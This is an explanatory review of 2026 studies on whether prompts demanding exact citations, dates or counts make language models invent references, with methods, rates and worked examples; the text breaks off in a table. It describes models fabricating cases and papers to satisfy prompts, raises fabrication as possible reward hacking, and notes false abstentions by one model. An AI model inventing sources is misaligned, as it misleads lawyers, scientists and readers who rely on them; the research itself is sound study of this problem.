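# Whether demanding precise, authoritative citations makes language models invent references

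## What counts as a fabricated reference and how it is counted

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can support their answers with references to court cases, statute sections or scientific papers. Some of these references are to cases or papers that do not exist, although their names, dates and numbers look right. Lawyers have included such references in court filings, and scientists have published them in journals. Many users and developers tell the model to answer as an expert and always name an exact source, hoping to get more reliable answers. Whether that instruction itself causes models to invent references is an open question that experiments can test.

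Suppose a law firm tells a chat assistant, "You are a senior lawyer. Always cite the exact case." A client asks whether a landlord may keep a deposit to pay for repainting. The assistant might state a rule and cite *Pruitt v. Lakemont Rentals*, which it describes as a 2009 decision of an Ohio appeals court, although no such case exists. Or it might state the same rule and add that it can't confidently name a case. The second reply breaks the firm's instruction, but it is the only honest one if the model has no real case to offer.

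The firm's instruction is a system prompt, standing text that a developer places ahead of whatever the user types. It combines several elements that an experiment has to separate. "You are a senior lawyer" is a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a given kind of person. "Always cite" is a citation demand, an instruction to support the answer with references. The word "exact" adds a precision constraint, which is any further condition on the references, such as a fixed number of them, a date range, a page, or a DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers give a paper). The instruction doesn't cover what to do when there is no source. Replying that there is none, instead of answering, is called abstention. In a false abstention, the model declines although a correct answer or a real source was available to it.

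### How a model writes a reference

A closed-book model answers from what it learned in training, without search or documents. It generates text in small pieces called tokens, computing at each step which piece is likely to come next. It produces references the same way, without looking them up in a catalogue of cases or papers. This works well enough for a famous case, because the training text repeated its name and number so often that the correct string is also the most likely one. For an obscure case, the form (two parties, a volume, a court, a year) is still easy to predict but the content is not, and the model may fill in the details anyway. Resnik and Hosseini (2026), in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, think the problem is unlikely to go away completely, because it follows from how these models operate.

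Even references to real papers can contain errors that seem to come from this piece-by-piece writing. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined references that named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it. Only 51.7% of them had the correct author list. In the rest, the first author was typically correct and the coauthors were invented.

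How often a model includes any references depends on its training. Developers first train a base model only to continue text. They then train it further on example answers, human preferences or rewards to produce a post-trained model, the kind that chat assistants run on. Naboulsi (2026) compared the two in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Reward hacking means scoring well on the training measure while doing worse at what it was meant to measure.) The base version of OLMo-2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, put a reference in 5.3% of its answers, while the fully post-trained version did so in 76.3%.

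### Fabricated, misattributed, unverifiable, or just sloppy

Researchers use "hallucinated citation" loosely, and several different faults go by that name.

A fabricated reference points to a paper, case or statute section that does not exist, such as *Pruitt v. Lakemont Rentals*. A reference that joins a real title to another work's authors or number also counts, because no such work exists either. These hybrids are common. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, searched computing-education papers and confirmed 30 fabricated references, of which 13 were entirely invented and 17 attached false details to a real title. One reference they reprint credits "Conversing with Copilot", a real paper from 2023, to three people who did not write it.

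A misattributed reference cites a real source that does not say what the answer cites it for. *Brown v. Board of Education*, the US Supreme Court's 1954 ruling on school segregation, would have been one if the assistant had cited it to support its advice on repainting. People made this mistake long before chatbots. Jergas and Baethge's 2015 review of medical journals, which *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) cites, put the rate of quotation errors at 25.4%, and a later meta-analysis that Resnik and Hosseini cite puts it at almost 17%. Tests of fabrication mostly don't measure misattribution. Topaz and colleagues did not assess whether a real paper supported the passage. Naboulsi meant to count such cases separately but recorded none, probably because the automated judge tended to stop once it had established that a source existed.

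An unverifiable reference is one that the checker could neither match to a real work nor show to be invented. For example, the assistant might cite a 1987 ruling by a county court that never put its decisions online. The ruling may exist, but a checker working online can't tell.

Other references have only metadata errors, such as dating *Brown* to 1953, and the reader can still find the case in a minute. Conventions differ on when such errors make a reference fabricated. Naboulsi treats a real work with the wrong year or venue as real, but a real title with a different work's authors as fabricated. The benchmark *CiteAudit* (2026) is stricter and labels any reference with errors in two or more fields as hallucinated, which would include a real paper with the wrong venue and identifier.

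### How researchers check

Checking usually starts with software that splits each reference into title, authors, year, venue and identifier, and then searches public indexes for a match. Crossref registers DOIs, OpenAlex is an open catalogue of scholarly work, PubMed covers biomedicine, and CourtListener holds US court opinions. Since titles rarely agree letter for letter, the software computes a similarity score and applies a cut-off. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, used this one:

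*s* = 0.60*t* + 0.20*a* + 0.15*y* + 0.05*v*

Here *t* is title similarity, *a* is the overlap of the authors' surnames, *y* is the agreement of the years and *v* is venue similarity, each running from 0 to 1. A reference that scores 0.85 or more counts as existing, one that scores below 0.60 counts as fabricated, and anything in between counts as unresolved.

A hybrid reference with a real title, the right year and venue, but another paper's authors scores 0.60 + 0 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.80 and is counted as unresolved. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten models with a similar check that gave 60 points to the title and 20 each to authors and year, and accepted scores of 80 or more. The same hybrid would score 80 on that check and count as a confirmed match. Under Naboulsi's rule it is a fabrication. Topaz and colleagues would class it as verifiable, with an author error,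 as long as the identifier led to the paper. Some of the variation in published fabrication rates comes from these differences in classification.

The checks also make mistakes in both directions. A real source that no index holds looks the same as an invented one. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, point out that PubMed and Crossref do not reliably cover preprints, monographs or clinical guidelines, and lookups sometimes fail for technical reasons. Of their 500 answers from five models, 74.2% contained at least one hallucination when they excluded failed lookups, and 89.8% when they counted those as hallucinations. Naser had another model with web search recheck 75 references that the software had rejected, and 8 turned out to be real. Naser calls the published rates conservative, but this kind of error raises them. The librarian Aaron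 Tay ran 100 references from two academic search tools through a checker, which flagged seven as suspicious, though all seven were real. Academic indexes do not cover case law, so Naboulsi recorded a case that CourtListener could not match as unverifiable instead of fabricated.

Some fabrications also go undetected. Zhao, Tang and Qian checked 35 of their "unresolved" references by hand and judged 16 fabricated and 4 real, with 15 still undecided. Naboulsi hand-checked 20 references that the matching software had accepted as real and found that only 12 were. In that study, a language model with web search did the second round of judging, and 48 of 60 references it called fabricated were. One person supplied all of those hand labels, so they are somewhat uncertain too.

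Ready-made tools show the same trade-off. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five of them on 104 references that they had verified themselves, 71 sound and 33 faulty. RefChecker missed only 1 faulty reference but flagged 36 of the sound ones. HalluCiteChecker flagged 20 sound references and missed 15 faulty ones. Indexes are also becoming less reliable. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found a growing number of works in Google Scholar that match no real publication and are listed only because other papers cite them, so a search there can seem to confirm a paper that doesn't exist.

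### What to divide by

After labeling every reference, researchers use the labels to calculate a rate, and their choice of denominator can reverse the result. In a hypothetical example, a model answers the same 100 questions under two prompts.

| | No citation demand | "Cite five sources" |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with any reference | 40 | 100 |
| References in total | 40 | 500 |
| Fabricated references | 20 | 100 |
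| Answers with at least one fabricated reference | 20 | 60 |
| Rate per reference | 50% | 20% |
| Rate per answer | 20% | 60% |

The demand for five sources has made the model much more reliable by the rate per reference, but three times worse by the rate per answer. Both figures are correct, but they matter to different people. Someone collecting leads for a literature search, who will look up each one anyway, cares about the rate per reference. A lawyer who plans to file the whole answer cares about the rate per answer, since one invented case is enough to spoil a brief.

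The rate per answer also has a weakness, because it counts an answer without references as clean. That is fair if the answer states that the model has no source, but less fair if it just omits the requested references. Suppose that, out of 100 answers each, one model gives a single reference in 5 and invents all five, while another gives a single reference in 80 and invents 16. Per answer, the first fabricates at 5% and the second at 16%, so the first looks better, even though none of its references are real and four in five of the second's are.

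Naboulsi counts an answer with no references as not fabricated, and warns that base models' low fabrication rates partly reflect their failure to do what the prompt asked. Chat assistants also vary in how much they cite. In Naser's test, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini gave 3,555 references and Meta's Llama 4 Scout gave 8,952 in response to the same prompts.

### How often models fabricate

Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* reports 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimated 146,932 for 2025 alone across four large collections of papers, using the rate of failed matches from before chatbots as their baseline. Audits like these count the fabricated references that authors and editors let through, but they cannot show which model wrote a reference or what the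 prompt asked for.

Topaz and colleagues took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models to supply it in full, with title, authors, journal, year and an identifier. The models were released between March 2023 and May 2026, and none had web search. The researchers looked up every title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar and reviewed near matches by hand. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that was in none of the four indexes. This fabrication rate ranged from 10.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral. The five models released in 2026 had a lower rate than the full group, at 35.3%, and got every part of the reference right in 31.8% of responses.

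By the definition used here, 55.4% is if anything too low, because in another 12.0% of responses the title was real but no identifier led to it. Some of these responses mixed details from two papers, such as the title of a cardiovascular study with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper. The task was also hard, because 50 of the 69 references that the researchers removed had been fabrications in the printed paper. For some passages there may have been no suitable reference, and the right response would have been to abstain.

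Few models declined often. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to give a reference 52.1% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 14.9%, while every other model declined less than 3% of the time. The choice of denominator therefore changes which model ranks best. Opus 4.8 has the lowest fabrication rate of the 26 models over all responses, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 13.0%. When only responses that gave a reference are counted, the rate for Opus 4.8 is 21.3%, and Sonnet 4.5, which hardly ever declined, has the lowest rate. Sonnet 4.5 also named a real paper with a working identifier in 76.6% of its responses, which suggests that some of the refusals by Opus 4.8 were false abstentions.

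These figures are for models working without web search, and search changes them a great deal. In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots with search for clinical studies. They matched 7,676 of the citations to a study and could not resolve 23. The 26-model test also cannot show whether demanding citations changes the fabrication rate, because every prompt explicitly asked for a complete reference and there was no comparison group of prompts without that demand.

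## What happens when a prompt asks for citations

Testing whether a demand for citations causes fabrication requires asking the same model the same question with and without the demand. Naboulsi (November 2026) did this with 900 questions and twelve models. When the prompt asked for at least two citations, the share of answers with a fabricated reference rose from 34.2% to 73.7% in post-trained models but fell from 9.0% to 0.8% in base models. The rise in post-trained models is fairly robust, but more than half of it may come from the models giving more references per answer, and none of the twelve models is a frontier system.

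### Nine hundred questions, four prompts

Naboulsi pre-registered the hypotheses, the statistical models and the rules for excluding data before querying any language model. The question set, also final by then, covers US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. Each field has 100 questions about well-known cases or papers, 100 about obscure ones (with 2 to 49 citations), and 100 for which no source exists.

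The questions without a source took the most care because the works they ask about must not exist. Naboulsi searched four indexes for each candidate and threw out any whose title partly matched a real one. A second check, for similarity of meaning, removed candidates that closely resembled a real work with a different title. All the real works date from before 2023, so that they could have been in every model's training data.

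The models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. The comparison needs base models, and the commercial services don't offer theirs. Naboulsi's three base models are Meta's Llama 3.1 in two sizes (8 and 70 billion parameters) and OLMo-2 from the Allen Institute for AI. The other nine models are three successive post-trained versions of each.

Every model answered every question under four prompts, without a system prompt:

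- The neutral prompt was the question and nothing else.
- The citation prompt added a request for "at least two academic citations" in standard format, with authors, year, title, and venue or DOI.
- The uncertainty prompt told the model to say so plainly if it wasn't certain that a source existed, because "uncertainty is preferred over a wrong citation".
- The length prompt asked for a detailed answer of at least three paragraphs and didn't mention sources.

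The length prompt controls for answer length. A citation demand might raise fabrication just by making the model write more, since a longer answer has room for more references.

The 43,200 answers contained 40,840 references. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained any fabricated reference. The main analysis excluded the 355 answers that cited only unverifiable sources.

### The rise, and who shows it

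The headline percentages are estimates from a regression that adjusts for differences between models and between questions. The raw figures show smaller changes in the same directions, from 39.5% to 68.9% for post-trained models and from 15.8% to 2.5% for base models.

Asking for more text raised the fabrication rate of post-trained models to about 45%, about 11 points above the neutral prompt. Asking for citations raised it by a further 28 points. The pattern also holds in each field. The citation prompt's effect differed between post-trained and base models by 48.5 points in science, 48.9 in medicine and 42.5 in law.

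Under the citation prompt, the three base models mostly stopped citing, and Naboulsi notes that base models often repeated the prompt back. The fall in base models is therefore not a sign of honesty.

The table pools all twelve models. The last three columns give the share of answers with a fabricated reference, by type of question.

| Prompt | Answers with any reference | References per answer | Well-known source | Obscure source | No source exists |
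|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 67.7% | 0.87 | 16.2% | 29.4% | 55.0% |
| Citation | 66.6% | 1.48 | 44.9% | 50.9% | 60.8% |
| Uncertainty | 31.9% | 0.46 | 11.4% | 8.2% | 13.9% |
| Length | 70.2% | 0.97 | 13.8% | 30.3% | 68.1% |

The citation prompt increased fabrication most on questions about well-known works, where good sources were available. Fabrication rose by 29 points on these questions and by only 6 on questions with no source, where it was already high. One likely reason is that the prompt demanded two references. If a question is about one famous case, a model can cite that case correctly and still need a second reference.

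On questions with no source, the length prompt produced more fabrication than the citation prompt. Naboulsi mentions this but draws no conclusion from it, because the figures mix base and post-trained models. Still, it suggests that a model asked to write three paragraphs about something that doesn't exist can invent sources even when the prompt doesn't ask for them.

The citation prompt also sets a minimum number of citations and a format. Both are precision constraints, and the experiment can't separate their effects from that of simply asking for citations. The prompt suits law especially poorly, because it asks for "academic" citations, with authors and a venue, to answer questions about court opinions. Law had the steepest rise in fabrication rate of the three fields, from 17.9% to 53.7%, and the most references per answer under that prompt, at 1.94. Its starting rate is low partly because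 the checkers couldn't determine whether 9.4% of the legal references were real, and unverifiable references don't count as fabricated.

### Smaller effects under the original scoring

The registered plan would have given a smaller effect. Under that plan, an AI judge with web search examined only the references that the matching software had failed to confirm, and all the others counted as real. Naboulsi checked some of those others by hand and found that this rule was unreliable. Before running the main analysis, Naboulsi had the judge re-examine 6,852 references that the software had accepted, and it classified 1,836 of them as fabricated.

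This correction affected the four prompts unequally. Verdicts on answers to the citation prompt relied most on the software, and a missed fabrication could have changed 26.4% of them, compared with 14.6% for the length prompt. Under the original scoring, the rise in post-trained models is therefore from 31.7% to 57.2%, or 25.5 points instead of 39.5, and the lead over the length prompt is 12.6 points instead of 28.4. Both scorings support the same conclusion, but "25 to 40 points" is a safer estimate of the effect's size than either figure alone.

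Naboulsi registered 23 models but ran only 12 because the computing budget was limited. After the first results were in, Naboulsi added three more of the registered models: a second post-trained version of the larger Llama, and the base and post-trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. With all 15 models, the rise among post-trained models is almost the same, from 35.2% to 74.9%.

The base-model result did not survive as well. The raw rates for the four base models, under the neutral and then the citation prompt, were:

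| Base model | Neutral | Citation |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 13B | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 47.8% | 71.7% |

The Qwen base model responded to the citation prompt just as a chat assistant would. Naboulsi doesn't know why, but notes that a model released as a base model is not guaranteed to behave like one. Asking for citations therefore reduced fabrication in only three of the four base models, and the estimated fall across all four is only 1.8 points. The rise in fabrication among post-trained models is the more reliable finding.

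### What the uncertainty prompt did

Telling the models that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation cut the share of answers with any reference from 67.7% to 31.9%. Fabrication fell for every type of question, and it fell most where no source existed, from 55.0% to 13.9%.

The models also seem to have become a little more selective about what they cited. Dividing the pooled fabrication rates by the share of answers that cited anything shows that about half of the citing answers contained a fabrication under the neutral prompt, compared with about a third under the uncertainty prompt. Still, most of the reduction in fabrication came from not citing. Some of the references the models left out may have been real, which would make those answers false abstentions.

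The direction is clear, but Naboulsi could not estimate the size of the effect precisely. The prompt helped some models far more than others, and in the fullest version of the regression its effect varied more from model to model than that of any other prompt. When Naboulsi reran the analysis on subsets of the data as a check, the margin of error on this one effect spanned ten orders of magnitude. Estimates tend to become this imprecise when one of the groups contains almost no fabrications, because a regression on odds then can't distinguish a rate of one in a thousand from one in a million, so the wide margin is not a sign that the prompt did nothing.

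### How much comes from giving more references

An answer with two references has two chances to contain a fabricated one. If each reference has a probability *q* of being fabricated, independently of the others, then an answer with *n* references contains at least one fabrication with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Setting *q* = 0.342 matches the observed 34.2% for answers with one reference. The formula then gives 56.7% for two references and 71.5% for three. If a model moves from one reference per answer to two, a much larger share of its answers will contain an invented reference, even if it is no more likely to invent each one.

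The post-trained models went from roughly one reference per answer under the neutral prompt to roughly two under the citation prompt. The average over all twelve models rose from 0.87 to 1.48, but the base models lower that average because they gave only 2,130 references across all four prompts combined. The post-trained models must therefore have given between 0.9 and 1.2 references per answer under the neutral prompt, and between 1.7 and 2.0 under the citation prompt.

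By this rough estimate, the second reference accounts for about 22 of the 39.5 points. To reach 73.7%, the chance that any single reference is fabricated must also rise from 34% to about 49%. Much less is left to explain under the original scoring, where adding a second reference would by itself raise the figure from 31.7% to 53.4%, compared with the observed 57.2%.

The calculation is crude because it assumes that every answer has the average number of references and that each reference is fabricated independently of the others. Two references in the same answer concern the same question, so a model that knows nothing about the topic will probably invent both. If fabrications cluster this way, the extra references explain less of the rise than calculated.

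Naboulsi addressed the same question by adding the number of references to the regression on fifteen models. Before this adjustment, the citation prompt multiplied the odds of fabrication 6.75 times as much in post-trained models as in base models. After it, the figure was 2.28, or 1.48 under the original scoring. This doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of the number of references either, because the citation prompt caused the extra references. But it agrees with the arithmetic that a large share of the prompt's effect comes from the number of references, and that some remains when that number is held fixed.

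Extra references add to the harm for anyone who relies on the whole answer, because the risk that at least one is invented grows quickly with the length of the list. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models produce references in 40 areas of computer science. Between 14.2% and 94.9% of the references were invented, depending on the model. Even at the lowest rate, a list of ten would have a 78% chance of containing at least one invented reference, if the errors were independent.

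### Did the neutral questions already ask for a source?

The neutral prompt added nothing to the question, but the question itself may have been a request for a source. Naboulsi keeps most of the 900 questions private so that future models can't train on them. The paper describes the questions about well-known works as items that "ask for citations that exist", and the design depends on each question either having a correct citation or having none.

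The answers suggest the same thing. At least 70% of the post-trained models' answers to the neutral prompt contained a reference, even if we assume that all the base models' answers with references, across every prompt, came from the neutral one. Chat assistants don't include references that often when people ask ordinary questions, such as why the sky is blue.

So the experiment probably compares a question that already points toward a particular source with the same question plus a formal demand for two sources. The 34.2% is therefore likely higher than the rate at which a model fabricates when nobody has mentioned sources. If so, the full effect of a citation demand is larger than the one measured. But naming a source was the whole task in these questions. A model can give a useful answer to a client's question about a rental deposit without naming any case, and we can't tell from this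 study how much a citation demand changes such answers.

### One annotator and a drifting judge

The percentages depend on an AI judge, which only one person, Naboulsi, checked, by labeling 150 references by hand without seeing the judge's verdicts. Naboulsi marked 73 of them as fabricated. The combined system of software and judge caught 78% of those 73, and Naboulsi had marked 78% of the references it called fabricated. The absolute rates could easily be off by several percentage points. The difference between prompts is more reliable, as long as the errors affected all four prompts about equally.

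The judge's inconsistency is a reason to doubt that. The judge worked through 31,980 references in sequence and labelled 36.9% of the first 16,500 as fabricated. It searched less during the next 7,500 and labelled 49.1% of them as fabricated. Its searching then recovered, but it still labelled 49.8% of the last stretch as fabricated. The mix of material was nearly the same throughout, so the change came from the judge rather than the references.

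A harsher judge raises all the rates, but it creates a gap between prompts only if it becomes harsher on one than on another. Naboulsi tested for that in several ways. A comparison of the three periods found no significant difference between prompts (*p* = 0.12), although the same test on partial data had earlier given *p* = 0.04. A test based on how much the judge searched found a difference, but only for the uncertainty prompt. Naboulsi also had the judge assess 500 references again and found no difference between prompts, but the sample had only about 62 references per prompt from each of two periods, too few to detect a small difference.

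A more convincing check uses only the first period, before the judge changed, so later drift can't explain the result. In that period, the odds of a fabricated answer were 8.6 times as high with the citation prompt as with the neutral prompt (95% interval 7.2 to 10.3).

### No frontier models

The largest gap is in the choice of models. Naboulsi planned to include commercial models but did not include them in the main experiment. The models tested have between 8 and 72 billion parameters and are much weaker than the strongest assistants of late 2026.

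The only hint about commercial models comes from a pilot on Anthropic's Claude Haiku, in which the length prompt multiplied the odds of fabrication by 6.25 and the citation prompt by 2.79. Because of this, Naboulsi specified in advance that a similar result in the main study would count as a loss for the citation-specific explanation. The main study decisively found the opposite. A pilot on one small model isn't much evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that the demand for citations, rather than for a full and detailed answer, is what matters in every assistant.

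Newer models can also meet a citation demand with real references more often than OLMo-2 can. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 named a real paper with a working identifier in 75.8% of responses without any search, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 77.6%. By the formula above, if a model invents one reference in ten, giving two references instead of one would raise the share of answers with an invented reference from 10% to 19%, which is a smaller rise in percentage points but still nearly double. None of these studies compared prompts with and without a citation demand on a 2026 flagship model.

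### Is "no request, no fabrication" a finding?

Naser's audit, from March 2026, covers ten commercial models from seven developers but leaves out the largest systems. When asked to cite, the models produced 69,557 references, many of which could not be matched to a publication. They produced no references in 3,030 replies to prompts without a citation request. This looks like the clearest result in the field. Naser concludes that the prompt induces fabrication, which is not an intrinsic tendency of the models.

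The wording of the control prompt undermines this. Its system prompt included the instruction "Do NOT cite specific papers, authors, or references", and the user's message repeated the ban, so zero references in 3,030 replies is what we would expect if the model followed instructions. The software that searched these replies was also stricter than the one used for the other conditions. It required two signs of a formal reference, such as an author and year together with a journal name, so it would have missed a passing "as Smith (2019) showed".

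"No request, no fabrication" is therefore close to a tautology, because the prompt forbade references and a model that gives none can't fabricate any. The control still supports a narrower but useful finding, that all ten models, including some that often fail when asked to cite, can explain the same topics without a single formal reference if told to. Instructions can therefore prevent fabricated references.

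Naser didn't test the ordinary case, where the user asks a question and nobody mentions references. Naboulsi's neutral prompt is the closest to this, and post-trained models cited freely there, but the questions probably led them to cite.

Assistants with web search cite sources by default, so asking for citations adds much less than it otherwise would. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview on mental-health questions, counted an average of 16.6 citations per English answer when the prompt contained only the question, and 19.9 when it ended with "List your Sources." Most of that small increase came from ChatGPT, which went from 27.3 to 37.2. Perplexity's average barely changed, and Google's fell slightly.

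### Why "recent" and "seminal" both exceed the average

Another of Naser's comparisons is more informative about prompts that do ask for citations. The models had to list at least eight papers on each of 101 topics. Half of the prompts asked for the most important and influential papers (Naser's "seminal" framing), and half asked for significant recent advances within a date window. The share of references that failed to match a real work was 55.0% for the seminal framing and 74.1% for the recent one. Every model did worse on recent papers, by 12 points (GPT-5-mini) to 24 points (Llama 4 Scout).

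Naser's explanation is that recent papers appear rarely in the training text or came out too late to be in it. The differences between fields fit this explanation. The failure rate was 26.6% for research on language processing and AI, much of which is free online, and 50.1% for structural engineering, much of which requires a subscription.

Of all 69,557 references, 40,529 matched a real work, so 41.7% failed. This is lower than both the seminal and the recent rate, so there must be a third group of references with a lower rate. Naser doesn't discuss this, but the appendix describes a task that could explain it, in which the model had to select five papers from a list of candidates without adding any. A model that copies from a list has little opportunity to invent references, so including this task would lower the overall rate.

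If that is right, the rates for individual models also understate how often the models fail when they have to recall papers from memory. Those rates run from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

A second problem works in the opposite direction, because many of the references counted as failures appear to be real. A reference fails if its match score is below 80 out of 100, and 58.3% of the failures scored between 65 and 79. Naser had a model with web search recheck 75 references from that band, and 71 turned out to be genuine. Counting the whole band as real lowers the overall failure rate from 41.7% to 17.4%. Only 6% of the failures bore no detectable resemblance to any indexed work. The 74.1% for recent papers is therefore a rate of unmatched references. The share that are fabrications in the sense used here is lower, but the audit doesn't give it separately for the two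 framings.

In both framings, the prompt also included the sentence "Only cite papers you are confident exist," right before the demand for at least eight references. A model that was confident of only three papers could not follow both instructions. The two GPT-5 models gave less than half as many references as most of the others and had the two lowest failure rates, which may mean that they gave more weight to the first instruction. Most of the other models came much closer to eight.

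## What happens when the prompt also fixes the number, date or exact section

Restricting references to recent years does the most damage of the precision constraints that researchers have tested. In one experiment, it cut the share of GPT-4o's references that matched a real work from 23.5% to 1.9%. Asking for more references hurts weak models but can help a strong one, and prescribing a citation style makes no measurable difference. In law, the result depends on whether the prompt asks for a case or a section of a statute.

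### How a condition forces an invention

In the rental deposit example, suppose the model remembers six real cases on repainting. If the prompt asks for one case, any of the six will do. If the firm wants an Ohio case, perhaps two remain, and if the case must also date from 2020 or later, perhaps none. The invented *Pruitt v. Lakemont Rentals* fits every version of the request, because the model can date it 2021 instead of 2009.

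Suppose a prompt demands *k* references and the model has memorized *m* real works that meet all the conditions. If *m* is smaller than *k*, the model has to invent a work, bend a condition or leave a gap for at least *k* − *m* of the references. Asking for a fixed number of references raises *k*, and asking for a date range lowers *m*. *k* − *m* is only a minimum, because models also invent references on topics where they have memorized real ones.

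Requiring a DOI, page numbers or a complete author list excludes few real works, but each adds a detail that the model must reproduce. A model that has learned only a work's title can fill in the rest with plausible details.

### Recent papers only

Zhao, Tang and Qian published the most direct test in March 2026. They put 144 questions (such as "What evidence supports...") to four models without search, under five prompts, and collected 17,443 references. The baseline prompt already demanded five references, so the experiment measures the effect of adding further conditions. The second prompt restricted the references to a range of years. The third asked for a literature survey in three or four categories, with eight references. The fourth told the model not to claim access to memorized training documents, and the fifth combined all these conditions.

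The table gives the share of references that matched a real work.

| Model | Five references | Five, within a date window | Survey with eight | All conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% | 11.9% | 47.5% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 1.9% | 20.3% | 0.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 0.8% |

The models almost never cited references outside the date window. At most 2.6% of a model's references fell outside it, and only 0.1% of GPT-4o's did. A developer who checked only that the years were right and the format was complete would have concluded that the prompt worked.

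About half of the references under the date window remained unresolved, so not all of the lost matches are proven inventions. The share of references that the software classed as fabricated still rose, from 15.7% to 34.7% for Claude Sonnet and from 28.1% to 45.1% for GPT-4o. When Zhao and colleagues redistributed the unresolved references according to their hand checks, the effects stayed in the same direction.

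They emphasize that combining the conditions gave the worst results, but for Claude Sonnet the combination was barely worse than the date window alone (10.6% against 11.9%), so the window accounted for nearly all of the effect. The instruction about training documents, which isn't a precision constraint, had little effect on its own. It mainly led models to leave out more DOIs, which made their references harder to check.

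All 144 windows ended in 2025, and half of them covered five years or less. The experiment therefore tested prompts that demand recent work, including work from after GPT-4o's release in 2024, and doesn't show that date ranges in general are harmful. Xu and colleagues grouped the references from their 13 models by the publication year the models gave, and found that 27.6% of those dated 2000 were invented, compared with 98.75% of those dated 2025. A window from 1995 to 2005 should therefore do much less harm, although neither study tried one. Naser's comparison of "recent" and "seminal" papers also supports this expectation.

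These models are now old, but newer ones with web search still do worse on recent papers. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for a complete bibliographic entry for each. The share of correct fields was 27.7 percentage points lower for papers from 2025 and 2026 than for highly cited older ones. Because each prompt named a real paper, the study mostly measures wrong details and doesn't show how often a newer model would invent a paper to fit a requested date range.

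### Asking for more references

Claude Sonnet's improvement under the survey prompt is the clearest exception to the idea that stricter prompts produce more invented references. Its share of matched references rose by 9.4 points (95% interval 2.8 to 16.2), while its share of fabricated ones barely changed, from 15.7% to 16.1%.

Multiplying these rates by the number of references gives the counts for a typical answer. With five references, Claude Sonnet gave about 1.9 that matched a real work and 0.8 that the software classed as fabricated. With eight, both counts rose, to 3.8 and 1.3.

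Unlike Claude Sonnet, Qwen did worse on the longer survey list, giving only 0.15 matched references compared with about 0.45 in a list of five. In the survey, 54.7% of its references were classed as fabricated, the highest share in the study. Claude Sonnet could apparently recall more real papers when asked for a longer list, while Qwen could not. But the survey prompt changed the task as well as the number of references. A survey of several approaches calls for the standard works in a field, which a large model is likely to remember, so Claude Sonnet's gain may come from the broader task.

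Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, tested the effect of the number of references requested more cleanly, by keeping everything else the same. They asked nine open models for 5, 10 or 15 references on each of 50 computer science topics, in eight citation styles, and collected 108,000 references. In all nine models, the share with a correct title fell each time the number requested rose. It fell from 55.2% to 43.1% to 34.4% for the instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B, but only from 45.8% to 40.2% over the whole range for Qwen2.5-32B.

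Error rates also varied with position in the list. They were lowest for the first two references, rose sharply at the third, and then stayed roughly level. Citation style had no measurable effect. Error rates for any two of the eight styles, which included APA and IEEE, differed by less than four points in every field, and none of the differences was statistically significant. This is probably because a precision constraint like "Use APA format" rearranges the details of a reference without requiring new ones.

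Xu and colleagues also asked for 10, 20 or 30 references and found no consistent effect. The pattern that Chen and colleagues found within lists explains part of the disagreement. Suppose 70% of the first two references are real and 40% of all later ones. A list of 5 is then 52% real, a list of 10 is 46% real and a list of 30 is 42% real. Most of the drop occurs by the tenth reference, and the shortest list Xu and colleagues requested was 10.

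That can't be the whole explanation, because five of the nine models lost more than 13 points between 5 and 15 references. The other likely reason is the size of *m*. Xu and colleagues asked for papers from entire fields, such as computer vision, and most of their models were large commercial systems, which may be able to recall far more than 30 papers in a field. Chen and colleagues used models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and narrower topics, such as malware analysis.

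Newer models may also give more references than older ones. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a paper on a set of research-level mathematics problems, compares open models from 2025 with their 2026 successors, all without internet access. The successors cited far more references. The share that were fake rose in two of the four pairs (from 10.2% to 20.1% for DeepSeek), stayed level in one and fell in one. But the number of fake references per answer rose in all four pairs, and several-fold in three of them.

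### Narrow topics

A prompt can also leave fewer real works to cite by asking about a narrow or little-studied subject. Linardon and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental health, each with at least 20 references. The reviews covered three disorders, some more heavily researched than others. For each disorder, one review was a general overview and the other dealt only with digital treatments, such as therapy apps.

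| Disorder | Fabricated, general review | Fabricated, specialized review |
|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 1 of 35 | 3 of 33 |
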